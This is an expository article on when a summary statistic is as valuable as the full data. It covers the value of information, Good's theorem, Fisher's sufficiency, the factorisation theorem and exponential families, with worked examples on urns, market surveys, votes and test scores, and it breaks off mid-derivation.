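# When Is Learning a Summary of Several Signals as Good as Learning Them All?

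## What does it mean for a summary to be worth as much as the signals behind it?

A summary, or statistic, is any quantity computed from a set of observations, such as an average, a total, a count of votes, or an expert's yes or no. People often act on a summary without looking at the observations behind it. In *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) imagine the director of a clinic who has tried a new drug on 49 patients, has cured 22 of them, and must choose between this drug and an old one that cures half. The director could reread all 49 case files or decide from the two numbers alone. If the numbers lead to choices that are on average just as good, the director gains nothing by rereading the files. If they don't, the director will want to know how much worse the choices are.

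### States, signals and decisions

The state θ is the unknown fact or quantity that the decision depends on. For the director, it is the new drug's cure rate. A signal is an observation whose probability depends on the state. The full set of signals is X = (x1, ..., xn), and a summary is any function T(X) of them. The likelihood is the probability of the observed signals as a function of the state. The prior and posterior are the probabilities the decision maker gives to the states before and after learning something. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying each state's prior probability by its likelihood, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one.

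*The Value and Cost of Information* (Tamuz, 2026) gives the example of an urn that holds six red balls and four green ones if the state is 0, and four red and six green if it is 1. Someone who starts at even odds assigns state 1 a probability of 0.6 after drawing a green ball and 0.4 after drawing a red one. These two posteriors average to the prior of 0.5. The average posterior equals the prior for every signal, because a person who could predict which way a signal would push their beliefs should already have changed them.

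A decision problem is a set of actions with a payoff u(a, θ) for each action a in each state θ. The decision maker takes the action with the highest expected payoff. The value of information is how much the expected payoff of the best choice rises when the decision maker learns something before choosing:

V(X) = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | X) ] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Suppose a correct guess of the urn's state has a payoff of 1 and a wrong one has a payoff of 0. Without a draw, any guess has an expected payoff of 0.5. After one draw, the better guess has an expected payoff of 0.6 whichever colour came up, so the draw is worth 0.1.

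The payoff need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer's director counts cures, and they calculate that trying the new drug on 50 more patients would be worth 0.0206 cures for every patient affected by the final choice. They also expect the trial to lose about 2.3 cures among those 50 patients, because the new drug looks slightly worse than the old one. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the final choice affects more than about 112 people.

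### Why free information cannot hurt in expectation

Philosophers found it hard to explain why more information is better. Janina Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, illustrated the problem in 1931 with a face-down playing card. The card comes from an ordinary pack, so the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. But it has a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so why act on the one that rests on more? *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the puzzle from Hosiasson and earlier writers to A. J. Ayer, who raised it again in 1957, and the statistician I. J. Good, who answered it in a three-page note in 1967.

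Good's proof takes a few lines. For each action a and each signal x that might arrive, let f(a, x) = P(x) · E(u(a, θ) | x). This is the expected payoff of a if x arrives, weighted by the chance that x arrives. Adding up f(a, x) over all the signals gives the ordinary expected payoff of a. Someone who chooses at once must pick one action for all cases, and expects maxₐ Σₓ f(a, x). Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each signal separately, and expects Σₓ maxₐ f(a, x). For every x, the best action for that x does at least as well as any action fixed in advance, so

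Σₓ maxₐ f(a, x) ≥ maxₐ Σₓ f(a, x)

and free information never has a negative value. In the urn, guessing 1 has f = 0.3 for a green ball and 0.2 for a red one, and guessing 0 has the same numbers the other way round. The maxima add up to 0.6, while neither guess on its own adds up to more than 0.5. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare the two sides to tax policy: a government that may choose the best tax regime for each state of the US separately will raise total income at least as much as one that must impose a single regime on all fifty.

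The two sides are equal when a single action is optimal whatever the signal turns out to be. This happens with a second draw from the urn after the first ball is put back. After one green ball, 1 is the better guess. A second green ball makes 1 more likely, and a red one returns its probability to 0.5, where 1 is still as good a guess as 0. The second draw never gives a reason to switch, so it has no value to someone who only has to guess the state.

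Frank Ramsey had already reached the result by another route in the 1920s, in two manuscript pages published decades later as Ramsey (1990), *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. He plotted the expected payoff of the best action against the probability p of the unknown proposition and showed that the curve bends upwards. Learning something replaces p with one of several probabilities that average to p. Because the curve bends upwards, the average of its heights at those probabilities is greater than its height at p, and the difference is the value of what one learns.

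Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* lists conditions that the theorem's proof assumes without stating. Looking must not change the state or the available actions. Skyrms's counterexample is Lou Costello, who checks that a match is dry by lighting it, and so uses it up. The decision makers must also be certain that they will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action, a condition that fails for someone who compulsively picks the worst option. Ahmed and Salow stress that "free" information must take no time and lose no opportunities, as well as costing no money. They also argue that Good's premises can fail even when information is free in this sense. The gain is only in expectation, since free information can still be misleading.

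For summaries the theorem has an immediate consequence. T(X) is itself a signal, so its value cannot be less than zero. Someone who holds T(X) could go on to look at X for nothing, and by Good's theorem would not expect to lose by it. Therefore

0 ≤ V(T) ≤ V(X).

Good suggested treating the evidence one already has as a record, and consulting that record as another observation. A decision maker who uses only the summary T does not consult the record of the signals X, and V(X) − V(T) is the most it could be worth spending, in fees or hours, to consult it. The summary is worth as much as the signals when this difference is zero. Good's proof does not show when that happens.

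### A shop and two surveys

A shop is deciding whether to stock a new product. Stocking it brings a profit of θ thousand pounds, which may be negative, and not stocking it brings 0. The shop's prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so the two options initially have the same expected profit. Two market surveys are available. The first yields θ plus an error of variance 1, and the second yields θ plus an error of variance 4. The errors are normal with mean 0, and independent of each other and of θ.

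The payoff from stocking the product is θ, so the shop's decision depends only on the posterior mean of θ, M. If M is above zero, the shop stocks the product and expects a profit of M; otherwise it gets 0. Without any survey, it expects 0 whether or not it stocks the product. So the value of one survey, or of both together, is the expected value of max(0, M).

That depends on how widely M can vary, seen from before the surveys come in. Raiffa and Schlaifer prove two general facts about it. The mean of M equals the prior mean, here 0. The variance of M equals the prior variance minus the expected posterior variance, so whatever uncertainty the signals remove from θ reappears as spread in M. Here M is also normal. Writing s for its standard deviation,

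E[max(0, M)] = ∫₀^∞ m · e^(−m²/2s²) / (s√(2π)) dm = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.399 s.

We can find s from the precisions of the prior and the signals. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error. When normal signals have independent errors, their precisions add to each other and to the prior's precision. The prior has precision 1, the first survey 1 and the second ¼. With the first survey alone, the total is 2, so the posterior variance is ½, the variance of M is 1 − ½ = ½, and s is √½ ≈ 0.707. The same calculation gives s in the other cases.

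| What the shop learns | Posterior variance | Standard deviation of M | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second survey only | 0.8 | 0.447 | 0.178 |
| First survey only | 0.5 | 0.707 | 0.282 |
| Both surveys | 0.444 | 0.745 | 0.297 |
| θ itself | 0 | 1 | 0.399 |

A shop that reads only the first survey is using a crude summary of the pair. That summary is worth 0.282, compared with 0.297 for both surveys. Even with both, the shop chooses wrongly about 23 per cent of the time, so their value is well below that of knowing θ.

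The factor 0.399 applies only because the shop is indifferent at the start. *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem* (Bickel, 2008) studies the general choice between a sure payoff and a normally distributed one. For a risk-neutral decision maker who is initially indifferent, a normal signal whose correlation with the state is ρ is worth ρ times the value of perfect information. The first survey has a correlation of 0.707 with θ, and 0.707 × 0.399 is 0.282, as in the table.

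Bickel uses an oil company to show how the rule can mislead. The company expects a well to bring in $10 million, with a standard deviation of $20 million. If the company is risk-neutral, perfect information would be worth $3.96 million to it. A seismic survey with a correlation of 0.5 costs $2 million. Bickel's formula puts the survey's value at about $0.83 million, because the company already leans towards drilling and only about one survey result in six would change its mind. The rule puts the value at half of $3.96 million, which makes the price look fair.

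### Enough for what?

Suppose an analyst reads both surveys, applies Bayes' rule with the shop's own prior, and tells the shop only whether to stock. For the decision as it stands, this verdict is worth the full 0.297, as much as the surveys themselves, because the shop does exactly what it would have done after reading them.

The verdict can be worth less than the surveys when the decision changes. If a rival product would earn a certain 0.5 from the same shelf, the new one is worth stocking only if M exceeds 0.5. The two surveys are then worth 0.112. The shop learns from the verdict only whether M is above or below zero. After a favourable verdict, the new product's expected profit is 0.595, so the shop stocks it, even though the rival would be the better choice in the many cases where M lies between 0 and 0.5. The verdict is therefore worth 0.047, less than half as much as the surveys.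 If the rival earned 0.6, the verdict would be worth nothing, since even a favourable one would not justify stocking the new product. Being enough for every decision is thus a much stricter requirement than being enough for one. An average of the two surveys weighted in proportion to their precisions meets it. Their plain average is not enough even for the shop's original choice.

A summary can also become worth less than the signals behind it when more information arrives later, even if the decision stays the same. Suppose that in the original choice, where the alternative earns 0, the shop later gets a third survey with an independent error of variance 1. A shop that kept both earlier surveys now has information worth 0.332 in all, while one that kept only the verdict has 0.322. The third survey may come out mildly against the product, and the best choice then depends on whether the earlier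 evidence was strongly or barely in favour, which the verdict does not record.

A summary that is enough for every decision is safer to rely on when more information may arrive. If one signal is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem, it remains so when the decision maker also receives a third signal, provided the third is conditionally independent of the first two, meaning unrelated to them once the state is known. Tamuz sets the proof as an exercise.

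## When does a summary lose nothing, whatever decision it is used for?

A properly weighted average of the shop's two surveys is enough for every decision, whereas the shop's verdict was enough for one. Statisticians call a summary that is enough for every decision sufficient. R. A. Fisher found this idea while comparing two formulas for the spread of a set of measurements. One averages the absolute deviations from the mean, and the other takes the square root of the average squared deviation.

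The astronomer Arthur Eddington had recommended estimating the spread from the sizes of the deviations rather than their squares. Fisher (1920), in *A mathematical Examination of the Methods of determining the Accuracy of Observation*, showed that the squares do better when the errors are normal. In large samples, the sizes require about 14 per cent more measurements to reach the same accuracy. Fisher then worked out how the two estimates vary together in samples of four. Among samples with the same estimate from the squares, the estimate from the sizes has the same distribution whatever the true spread is. The sizes therefore add no information about the spread once we know the estimate from the squares, but the squares can still improve an estimate made from the sizes. Stigler (2005), in *Fisher in 1921*, thinks this discovery must have come as a complete surprise.

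Two years later Fisher (1922), in *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics*, turned it into a general criterion. The purpose of statistics, on Fisher's account, is to reduce data: to replace a mass of figures too large for anyone to take in with a few that keep, ideally, all the relevant information. A summary T is sufficient if, for any given value of T, the distribution of every other summary is the same in all states. The full set of signals is itself a summary, the most detailed one there is, so the criterion amounts to this:

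P(X = x | T = t, θ) is the same for every state θ in which T = t can occur.

### The order of the cures

Raiffa and Schlaifer's clinic director has 49 case files, 22 of them cures. Suppose that each patient recovers with the same chance θ, independently of the others. Any particular record with t cures among n patients then has probability θᵗ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ, in whatever order the cures came. If C(n, t) is the number of possible orders, the probability of getting t cures in all is C(n, t) θᵗ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

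P(X = x | T = t, θ) = 1 / C(n, t)

and θ has cancelled. For 22 cures among 49 patients there are about 50 trillion orders, and once the director knows the total they are all equally probable, whether the drug cures a tenth of patients or nine tenths. The same holds for heads in a series of coin tosses. Kempthorne (2016), in *Sufficiency*, a set of lecture notes, describes the record as the product of two steps. First comes the number of successes, whose distribution depends on θ. Then comes an order for them, picked at random with no regard to θ.

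Anyone can carry out the random step. A director who has lost the files could mark 22 cards "cure" and 27 "failure", shuffle them and copy out the order. In every state, a record made this way has the same distribution as the real one, so the real record cannot be a better guide to the cure rate. Lehmann and Scheffe (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, credit this justification of sufficient summaries to Paul Halmos and L. J. Savage.

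The trick does not work with a cruder summary, such as whether more than half of the patients recovered. To make up a record from a "yes", the director would have to pick a number of cures from 25 to 49, and how often each number occurs depends on θ.

### The factorisation theorem

Checking the definition directly is laborious. Fisher complained that one would need to know how a summary varies jointly with an infinite number of others. The factorisation theorem, usually credited to Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, makes it enough to look at the likelihood. T is sufficient if and only if there are functions g and h such that

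p(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) · h(x)

for all signals x and all states θ. The state may appear only in g, and g may use the signals only through T.

When there are finitely many possible signals, the proof is short. Suppose first that T is sufficient. The signals x occur exactly when T takes the value T(x) and x then occurs given that value, so

p(x | θ) = P(T = T(x) | θ) · P(X = x | T = T(x)).

The first factor is a function of T(x) and θ, so it serves as g. The other does not involve θ because T is sufficient, so it serves as h.

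Now suppose that the likelihood factorises. The probability that T = t is the sum of p(x′ | θ) over all the signals x′ that T turns into t. Each term in the sum contains the same g(t, θ), so the sum is g(t, θ) times the sum of the h(x′). Dividing p(x | θ) by it gives

P(X = x | T = t, θ) = h(x) / Σ h(x′)

where x′ runs over the signals with T(x′) = t. The factor g has cancelled, and θ with it, so T is sufficient.

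For signals that vary continuously, densities replace probabilities. Lehmann and Scheffe use a general version of the criterion from Halmos and Savage's *Application of the Radon-Nikodym Theorem to the Theory of Sufficient Statistics* (1949). This version requires all the distributions in the model to have densities with respect to one common measure. Halmos and Savage warn that without this requirement, one natural formulation of the criterion is false.

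The theorem makes it easy to check the claim about the shop's two surveys, whose errors have variances 1 and 4. Leaving out constants, their joint density is

exp[−(x1 − θ)²/2 − (x2 − θ)²/8] = exp[θ(x1 + x2/4) − 5θ²/8] · exp[−x1²/2 − x2²/8].

The likelihood combines θ with the signals only through x1 + x2/4, so this sum is sufficient. So is the weighted average (4x1 + x2)/5, which is a rescaling of the sum. The plain average is not sufficient, because it loses information about θ. Survey results of (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same plain average, but the ratio of the first pair's likelihood to the second's is proportional to exp(0.75θ), which increases with θ. Results of (1, 0) are therefore better news for the product, and a shop that has only the plain average cannot tell which pair it has.

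### What the posterior and the state have to do with it

Put the factorised likelihood into Bayes' rule and h(x) appears in both the numerator and the denominator:

P(θ | x) = P(θ) g(T(x), θ) h(x) / Σ P(θ′) g(T(x), θ′) h(x) = P(θ) g(T(x), θ) / Σ P(θ′) g(T(x), θ′).

The posterior depends on the signals only through T. This is the Bayesian form of sufficiency, which Kempthorne traces to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, and it holds for every prior. In the other direction one prior is enough, provided there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them a positive probability. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

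p(x | θ) = [P(θ | x) / P(θ)] · P(x).

If the posterior depends on x only through T, so does the bracket. We can then take the bracket as g and P(x) as h, so T is sufficient.

Sufficiency can also be written as a conditional independence. Once T is known, the full signals and the state are unrelated:

P(x, θ | t) = P(x | t) · P(θ | t).

Normally the state generates the signals, and someone computes the summary T from them. If T is sufficient, the joint probabilities would be the same if the state generated T and a random device then generated the signals from T alone. The full set of signals is then a garbling of T, meaning a signal made from T by adding noise that does not depend on the state.

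### Sufficient summaries and decisions

Fisher's argument for sufficiency concerned the accuracy of estimates. Suppose two estimates T and S are both normal around θ in large samples, with standard deviations σ_T and σ_S and correlation r. Given T, the average value of S is θ + r(σ_S/σ_T)(T − θ). If T is sufficient, this average cannot depend on θ, so r(σ_S/σ_T) = 1 and σ_T = rσ_S. Since r is at most 1, a sufficient estimate has a standard deviation no larger than that of any other such estimate.

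Many decisions have payoffs that do not depend on the accuracy of an estimate, so we need a broader result. A summary T of the signals X is sufficient exactly when V(T) = V(X) in every decision problem.

One half of this follows from the Bayesian form. Given the signals x, the expected payoff of action a is the sum of u(a, θ)P(θ | x) over the states θ. If T is sufficient, P(θ | x) depends on x only through T(x). Someone who knows only T(x) therefore calculates the same expected payoff for every action, and has the same best action, as someone who has seen all of x. This is true for every x, and therefore on average, whatever the payoffs are.

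This proof uses priors, which Fisher criticized as arbitrary in his 1922 paper because a prior that treats all values of a quantity alike no longer does so when the quantity is measured on another scale. Kempthorne gives a proof without priors, using the director's shuffled cards. Suppose someone has only T, and there is a rule for choosing an action from the full set of signals X. They can draw a substitute set X* from the distribution of X given T, which is the same in every state, and apply the rule to X*. Since X* has the same distribution as X in each state, the rule leads to each action with the same probability, and so to the same expected payoff, in each state. Lehmann and Scheffe similarly prove that for any test of a hypothesis, there is another that uses only T and rejects the hypothesis with the same probability in every state.

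Suppose, for example, that someone has n measurements of θ with independent normal errors of variance 1, and estimates θ by the first measurement alone. The average of the n measurements is sufficient, and its error has variance 1/n. A person who has only the average can produce an estimate with the same distribution as the first measurement by adding independent normal noise with mean 0 and variance (n − 1)/n, which raises the variance to 1. Leaving out the noise gives a better estimate. Lehmann and Scheffe use a theorem of C. R. Rao and David Blackwell that generalizes this improvement. If an estimate is right on average in every state, then replacing it by its average over all the signals that share the same value of T gives an estimate that is still right on average and has no larger variance.

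The other half of the result says that an insufficient summary is worth less than the signals in at least one decision problem. Assume again that the possible signals are finite in number. If T is not sufficient, then for some value t there are two states, A and B, which both allow T = t but in which the signals behind t have different conditional distributions. Suppose the prior gives both states positive probability, and let

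c = P(T = t | A) / P(T = t | B).

Now offer the decision maker a bet that pays 1/P(A) if the state is A, loses c/P(B) if it is B, and pays nothing in any other state. Declining the bet also pays nothing. With f(a, x) as in Good's proof,

f(accept, x) = P(A) p(x | A) · 1/P(A) − P(B) p(x | B) · c/P(B) = p(x | A) − c · p(x | B).

Summing this over all the signals x that T turns into t gives P(T = t | A) − c · P(T = t | B), which is zero because of how c was chosen. Someone who learns only that T = t therefore has an expected payoff of zero whether they accept the bet or decline it.

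The terms of the sum cannot all be zero. If they were, p(x | A) would be c times p(x | B) for every x that T maps to t, and the conditional distributions in A and B would be the same after all. Since the terms add up to zero, at least one must be positive. Someone who sees the full signals accepts the bet when f(accept, x) is positive, declines it otherwise, and so expects a gain when T = t. For every other value of T, the full signals are worth at least as much as T by Good's theorem. So V(X) > V(T).

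Tamuz's urn, for example, is 60 per cent green in state 1 and 40 per cent green in state 0, and the two states start out equally likely. Someone draws three balls with replacement and reports only the majority colour. With both stakes halved, the bet given by the construction wins £1 in state 1 and loses £1.84 in state 0.

| What the decision maker learns | Probability of state 1 | Expected result of accepting |
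|---|---|---|
| Mostly green | 0.648 | £0.00 |
| Two green, one red | 0.600 | −£0.14 |
| Three green | 0.771 | £0.35 |

The bet is not worth taking after a report of "mostly green". Someone who saw all three balls would take it after three greens, which come up 14 per cent of the time, so seeing the full set is worth about 5p and the report is worth nothing. But the report is as good as the full set for guessing the state, since either one leads to the right guess 64.8 per cent of the time.

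The proof works for any prior that gives both A and B positive probability. A decision maker who is certain that the state is not A loses nothing when T makes A and B harder to tell apart.

### The smallest sufficient summary

A sufficient summary can still contain more than anyone needs. The director's complete record is trivially sufficient. The total number of cures is also sufficient, and so is the pair of counts for the first 25 patients and the other 24. Lehmann and Scheffe call a sufficient summary minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient summary. Anyone who has a sufficient summary can therefore work out the minimal one from it, as the director can work out the total from the pair or from the record.

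The posterior is a minimal sufficient summary when there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them a positive probability. It is a summary because it is a function of the signals, giving each set of signals x a list of probabilities, one for each state. It is sufficient by the Bayesian form, because the posterior depends on x only through itself. It is minimal because, for any sufficient summary S, the posterior depends on x only through S and so can be worked out from S. In the urn, where there are two states, a single probability is therefore a complete summary of the draws, however many there are.

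Lehmann and Scheffe construct the minimal summary without using a prior. They put two sets of signals, x and x°, in the same group if p(x | θ) = k · p(x° | θ) for some k that is not zero and does not depend on θ. The minimal summary is the name of the group. Signals in the same group have proportional likelihoods, and since Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities anyway, they lead to the same posterior from any prior. For tosses of a coin the ratio of the two likelihoods is

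[θ/(1 − θ)]^(t − t°)

which is constant only if the numbers of heads, t and t°, are equal. The number of heads is therefore minimal. For the director's 49 patients it reduces about 563 trillion possible records to 50 possible totals, and merging any two of these totals would lose something. Lehmann and Scheffe point out that the grouping is the same even if θ has only two possible values, as in the urn.

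An expert who reports a full posterior and the prior it started from passes on all the information the signals carry about the state. A listener with a different prior can divide the expert's posterior by the expert's prior to recover the likelihood, up to a constant factor, and then apply Bayes' rule with their own prior.

### The model behind the summary

All of these results assume a model p(x | θ), which gives the probability of each set of signals x in each state θ. A summary is sufficient only relative to that model.

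Take 100 readings of an unknown quantity m. If their errors are independent and normal with a known variance, their average is sufficient. Fisher describes another source of readings. A point lies at distance 1 from a long straight line, and m is the position on the line directly opposite the point. Someone draws lines through the point in random directions and records where each one crosses the long line. The density of the crossings is

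1 / (π[1 + (x − m)²])

which is now called a Cauchy distribution. It is symmetric around m, but extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. The average of 100 such readings has exactly the same distribution as a single one, so half the time it misses m by more than 1. The other 99 readings have added nothing to it. They are far from worthless, however: the median of the 100 has a standard error of only about 0.16. That the average is sufficient for normal readings is no evidence that it is of any use for these.

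The median is not sufficient for Cauchy readings either. Lehmann and Scheffe show that the minimal sufficient summary is the whole list of readings sorted by size, so only the order in which they arrived can safely be thrown away. This refutes Fisher's 1921 claim that the method now called maximum likelihood, which estimates θ by the value that makes the observations most probable, always yields sufficient summaries. The maximum likelihood estimate of m is a single number, from which the sorted list cannot be recovered. According to Stigler, the statistician Karl Pearson had rejected a note of Fisher's in 1916 and asked for a justification of the method, which sufficiency seemed to provide. Fisher made the claim in an abstract in November 1921. In the paper itself he was more careful, admitting that the proof was not rigorous and inviting readers to judge whether the method could ever fail.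 By 1925 he knew that it could.

Even when the model is right, the person who receives a sufficient summary must interpret it with that model. Suppose the shop's analyst reports a sufficient summary of the two surveys, their weighted average of 0.6. The average has precision 1.25 and the prior has precision 1, so the posterior mean is 0.6 × 1.25/2.25, or 0.333. If the shop mistakes the average for the result of the first survey alone, which has precision 1, it calculates a posterior mean of 0.3. It would then wrongly choose a rival product that would earn a certain 0.32 from the same shelf.

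A sufficient summary leaves out the detail needed to check whether the model is right. Suppose the director's 22 cures were the first 22 patients and the remaining 27 all failed to recover. If every patient had the same chance of a cure, this order is exactly as probable as any other with 22 cures, and has no bearing on θ. But a director who saw it would surely doubt that every patient had the same chance, and might ask whether the drug had gone off in storage. The total of 22 does not show the order. Kempthorne makes the same point about normal measurements whose variance is assumed to be 1. Their average is all that matters for θ as long as the assumption holds, but checking the assumption requires their deviations from the average. For someone unsure of the model, the model is a further unknown, and a summary that is sufficient for θ under each candidate model may still leave out evidence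 that would help to choose between them.

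## Which totals, averages and counts pass the test?

The factorisation theorem shows which everyday totals, averages and counts are sufficient. Often the answer is a weighted version of the familiar summary.

### Averages

The derivation for the shop's two surveys carries over to any number of signals. Suppose each signal xᵢ is θ plus an independent normal error with a known precision τᵢ. Leaving out constants, the joint density is

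exp[−½ Σ τᵢ(xᵢ − θ)²] = exp[θ Σ τᵢxᵢ − ½θ² Σ τᵢ] · exp[−½ Σ τᵢxᵢ²].

The only term in the log-likelihood that contains both the state and the signals is the state times Σ τᵢxᵢ. That sum is therefore sufficient, and so is the precision-weighted average, Σ τᵢxᵢ / Σ τᵢ. The plain average is sufficient only if all the precisions are equal, because raising x1 by 1 and lowering x2 by 1 leaves that average the same but changes Σ τᵢxᵢ by τ1 − τ2.

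TU Berlin's *Sufficient Statistics and the Exponential Family*, a teaching page for engineers, covers a receiver estimating the strength A of a transmission with a known pattern s₁, ..., sₙ. The receiver picks up yᵢ = A·sᵢ plus normal noise of constant variance, and the sufficient summary is Σ sᵢyᵢ. This follows the same rule, because yᵢ/sᵢ is a reading of A with precision proportional to sᵢ², and weighting it by sᵢ² gives sᵢyᵢ.

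The shop's two surveys have errors of variance 1 and 4. Their weighted average is worth 0.297, as much as both surveys together. Their plain average has an error of variance (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, and so a precision of 0.8. The posterior variance is then 1/1.8, M has a standard deviation of 0.667, and the plain average is worth 0.266. That is less than the 0.282 the first survey is worth alone, because the plain average gives the noisier survey the same weight. In general, the plain average of two such signals is worth more than the better signal alone only if the worse signal's error variance is less than three times as large.

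The loss from using the plain average instead of the weighted average shrinks when there are more signals. With one survey of variance 1 and nine of variance 4, the plain average is worth 0.341 and the weighted average 0.349.

### Votes

Now let the state be 0 or 1, and let several people vote on which it is. Voter i is right with probability pᵢ in either state, and the votes are conditionally independent. A vote for 1 multiplies the odds of state 1 by pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ), and a vote for 0 divides them by the same number. On a logarithmic scale each vote therefore adds or subtracts

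wᵢ = log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)]

and the sum of these weights, with a plus for each vote for 1 and a minus for each vote for 0, is sufficient.

If all the voters are equally reliable, the sum is the margin of victory times a constant, so a head count is sufficient. Once the margin is known, the number of voters gives no further information about the state. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, a vote of 12 to 10 and a vote of 2 to 0 both raise an even prior to 0.692.

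A head count is not sufficient when reliability varies. Suppose one voter is right 90 per cent of the time, two others are right 60 per cent of the time, and the two disagree with the one. The odds in favour of the single voter's side are 9/(1.5 × 1.5) = 4, so that side is right with probability 0.8. It would take six opposing weaker voters to outweigh the strong one. The majority of the three is right 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the strong voter alone. As with the surveys, the unweighted summary of all the signals is worth less than the best single signal.

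A voter with pᵢ = ½ has a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, because their vote for 1 is evidence for 0. The weights also change if voters are more reliable in one state than in the other. If a referee approves 90 per cent of sound papers and 50 per cent of unsound ones, an approval multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by 1.8, and a rejection multiplies them by 0.2. If all the referees have these approval rates, the number of approvals is still sufficient, but a majority is the wrong threshold. A paper that started at even odds has a 0.39 probability of being sound after two approvals and one rejection.

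### Test scores

An exam total is a count of right answers to questions that are not equally hard, so one might expect it to need weights too. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch devised a model in which it does not. In the Rasch model, a person of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability e^(θ−b) / (1 + e^(θ−b)). Write xᵢ = 1 for a right answer to question i and 0 for a wrong one. If the answers are conditionally independent, their joint probability is

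∏ e^(xᵢ(θ−bᵢ)) / (1 + e^(θ−bᵢ)) = [e^(θ Σxᵢ) / ∏(1 + e^(θ−bᵢ))] · e^(−Σxᵢbᵢ).

Only the raw total Σxᵢ appears together with θ, so the total is sufficient for ability.

If a candidate gets exactly one question right on a test with one easy and one hard question, the odds that it was the easy one are e^(b2−b1), where b1 and b2 are the difficulties of the easy and hard questions. These odds don't depend on the candidate's ability, θ. If they are 9 to 1, then at every level of ability, nine in ten candidates with a total of 1 solved the easy question. Solving only the hard one is therefore no sign of greater ability. The success is more impressive, but it comes with a failure on the easy question, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly.

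Linacre (1992), in *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?*, illustrates this with an examination board, adapting an example from Halmos and Savage. The board has a test of 20 questions but little time for marking, so it picks one question at random for each candidate and passes those who got it right. Later it buys a machine that reports only raw totals. The board can still reproduce its old procedure by picking a question at random, working out the probability that someone with the candidate's total got it right, and passing the candidate with that probability. In the long run the two procedures are equally accurate, though the board could do better than either by using the totals directly.

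The raw total is sufficient only if every question separates strong candidates from weak ones equally sharply. If sharpness varies, the chance of a right answer can be modelled as e^(a(θ−b)) / (1 + e^(a(θ−b))), where a measures how steeply the chance rises with ability. The exponent of the likelihood then contains θ Σaᵢxᵢ, so the sufficient summary is a total that weights each right answer by the sharpness of its question. The weights do not depend on difficulty. For two questions with sharpnesses of 2 and 1, the likelihood of solving only the sharper question, divided by that of solving only the other, is proportional to e^θ. The two outcomes therefore give different evidence about ability, although both have a raw total of 1. According to Linacre, the raw total also fails when it matters which of several equally difficult questions the test includes.

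### The shape of the error

Normal errors make an average sufficient, but other errors call for other summaries, even when all the signals are equally good. Suppose each signal is θ plus an independent error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The density of a signal is ½ if it lies within 1 of θ and zero otherwise. The likelihood of n signals is therefore

(½)ⁿ if max(x) − 1 ≤ θ ≤ min(x) + 1, and 0 otherwise.

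The smallest and largest signals together are sufficient. Readings of 3.2, 4.0 and 4.9 confine θ to the range from 3.9 to 4.2, and the middle reading could lie anywhere between the other two without changing the posterior. With 100 readings, the average has a standard error of 0.058, against 0.014 for the midpoint between the two extremes, and the average would need about 1,700 readings to match that accuracy. The midpoint is not sufficient on its own because it leaves out the distance between the extremes, and a larger distance leaves a narrower range for θ.

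For Cauchy errors, as Lehmann and Scheffe showed, nothing shorter than the sorted list of readings is sufficient. The reason is a piece of school algebra. The density of n readings is

1 / (πⁿ ∏[1 + (xⱼ − θ)²]).

The product is a polynomial in θ whose roots are the complex numbers xⱼ ± √−1. If two lists of readings have proportional likelihoods, their polynomials are the same and have the same roots, so the lists contain the same readings. Any summary that has the same value for two different sorted lists therefore loses information about θ.

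Dropping the order of the signals is safe in far more cases. Papadatos (2022), in *Order statistics from exchangeable random variables are always sufficient*, proves that the sorted list is sufficient whenever the signals are exchangeable, meaning that swapping any of them leaves their joint distribution unchanged.

### Which models allow a short summary?

The total of normal readings remains a single number however many readings there are, while the sorted list of Cauchy readings grows with every new one. Statisticians call a model an exponential family if its density has the form

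p(x | θ) = C(θ) · h(x) · exp[η₁(θ)t₁(x) + ... + ηₖ(θ)tₖ(x)].

For n independent signals the exponents add up, so the k totals Σt₁(xᵢ), ..., Σtₖ(xᵢ) are sufficient for any n.

| Signal | η(θ) | t(x) | Sufficient summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (1 for heads) with chance θ of heads | log[θ/(1 − θ)] | x | Number of heads |
| Reading of θ with normal error of known variance v | θ/v | x | Total of the readings |
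| Waiting time between customers who arrive at rate θ | −θ | x | Total waiting time |
| Normal reading with mean m and variance v both unknown | m/v and −1/(2v) | x and x² | Total and total of squares |

The waiting times are an example of Kempthorne's. The last row shows that an unknown error size adds a second number to the summary.

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem is the converse: under certain conditions, only exponential families have a sufficient summary of fixed length. Georges Darmois published a version in 1935, and E. J. G. Pitman and Bernard Koopman followed in 1936. Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, a set of lecture notes, states a modern form. For signals that are single numbers, it requires the following:

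- The n signals are conditionally independent and follow the same distribution.
- Their density is continuous, and it is positive on the same open interval in every state.
- There is a sufficient summary that consists of k numbers, where k is less than n, and that varies continuously with the signals.
- If k is greater than 1, the densities also have bounded and continuous slopes, except perhaps at a finite number of points.

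The model must then be an exponential family with at most k terms in the exponent. This follows even if the condition holds for only one sample size n.

The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two signals and a one-number summary T. Choose a reference state θ₀ and let φ(x, θ) = log[p(x | θ)/p(x | θ₀)]. Since T is sufficient, φ(x1, θ) + φ(x2, θ) depends on the signals only through T. Now change x1 and x2 together so that T stays constant. The sum must stay constant too, in every state at once. Writing φ′ for the slope of φ in x, this gives

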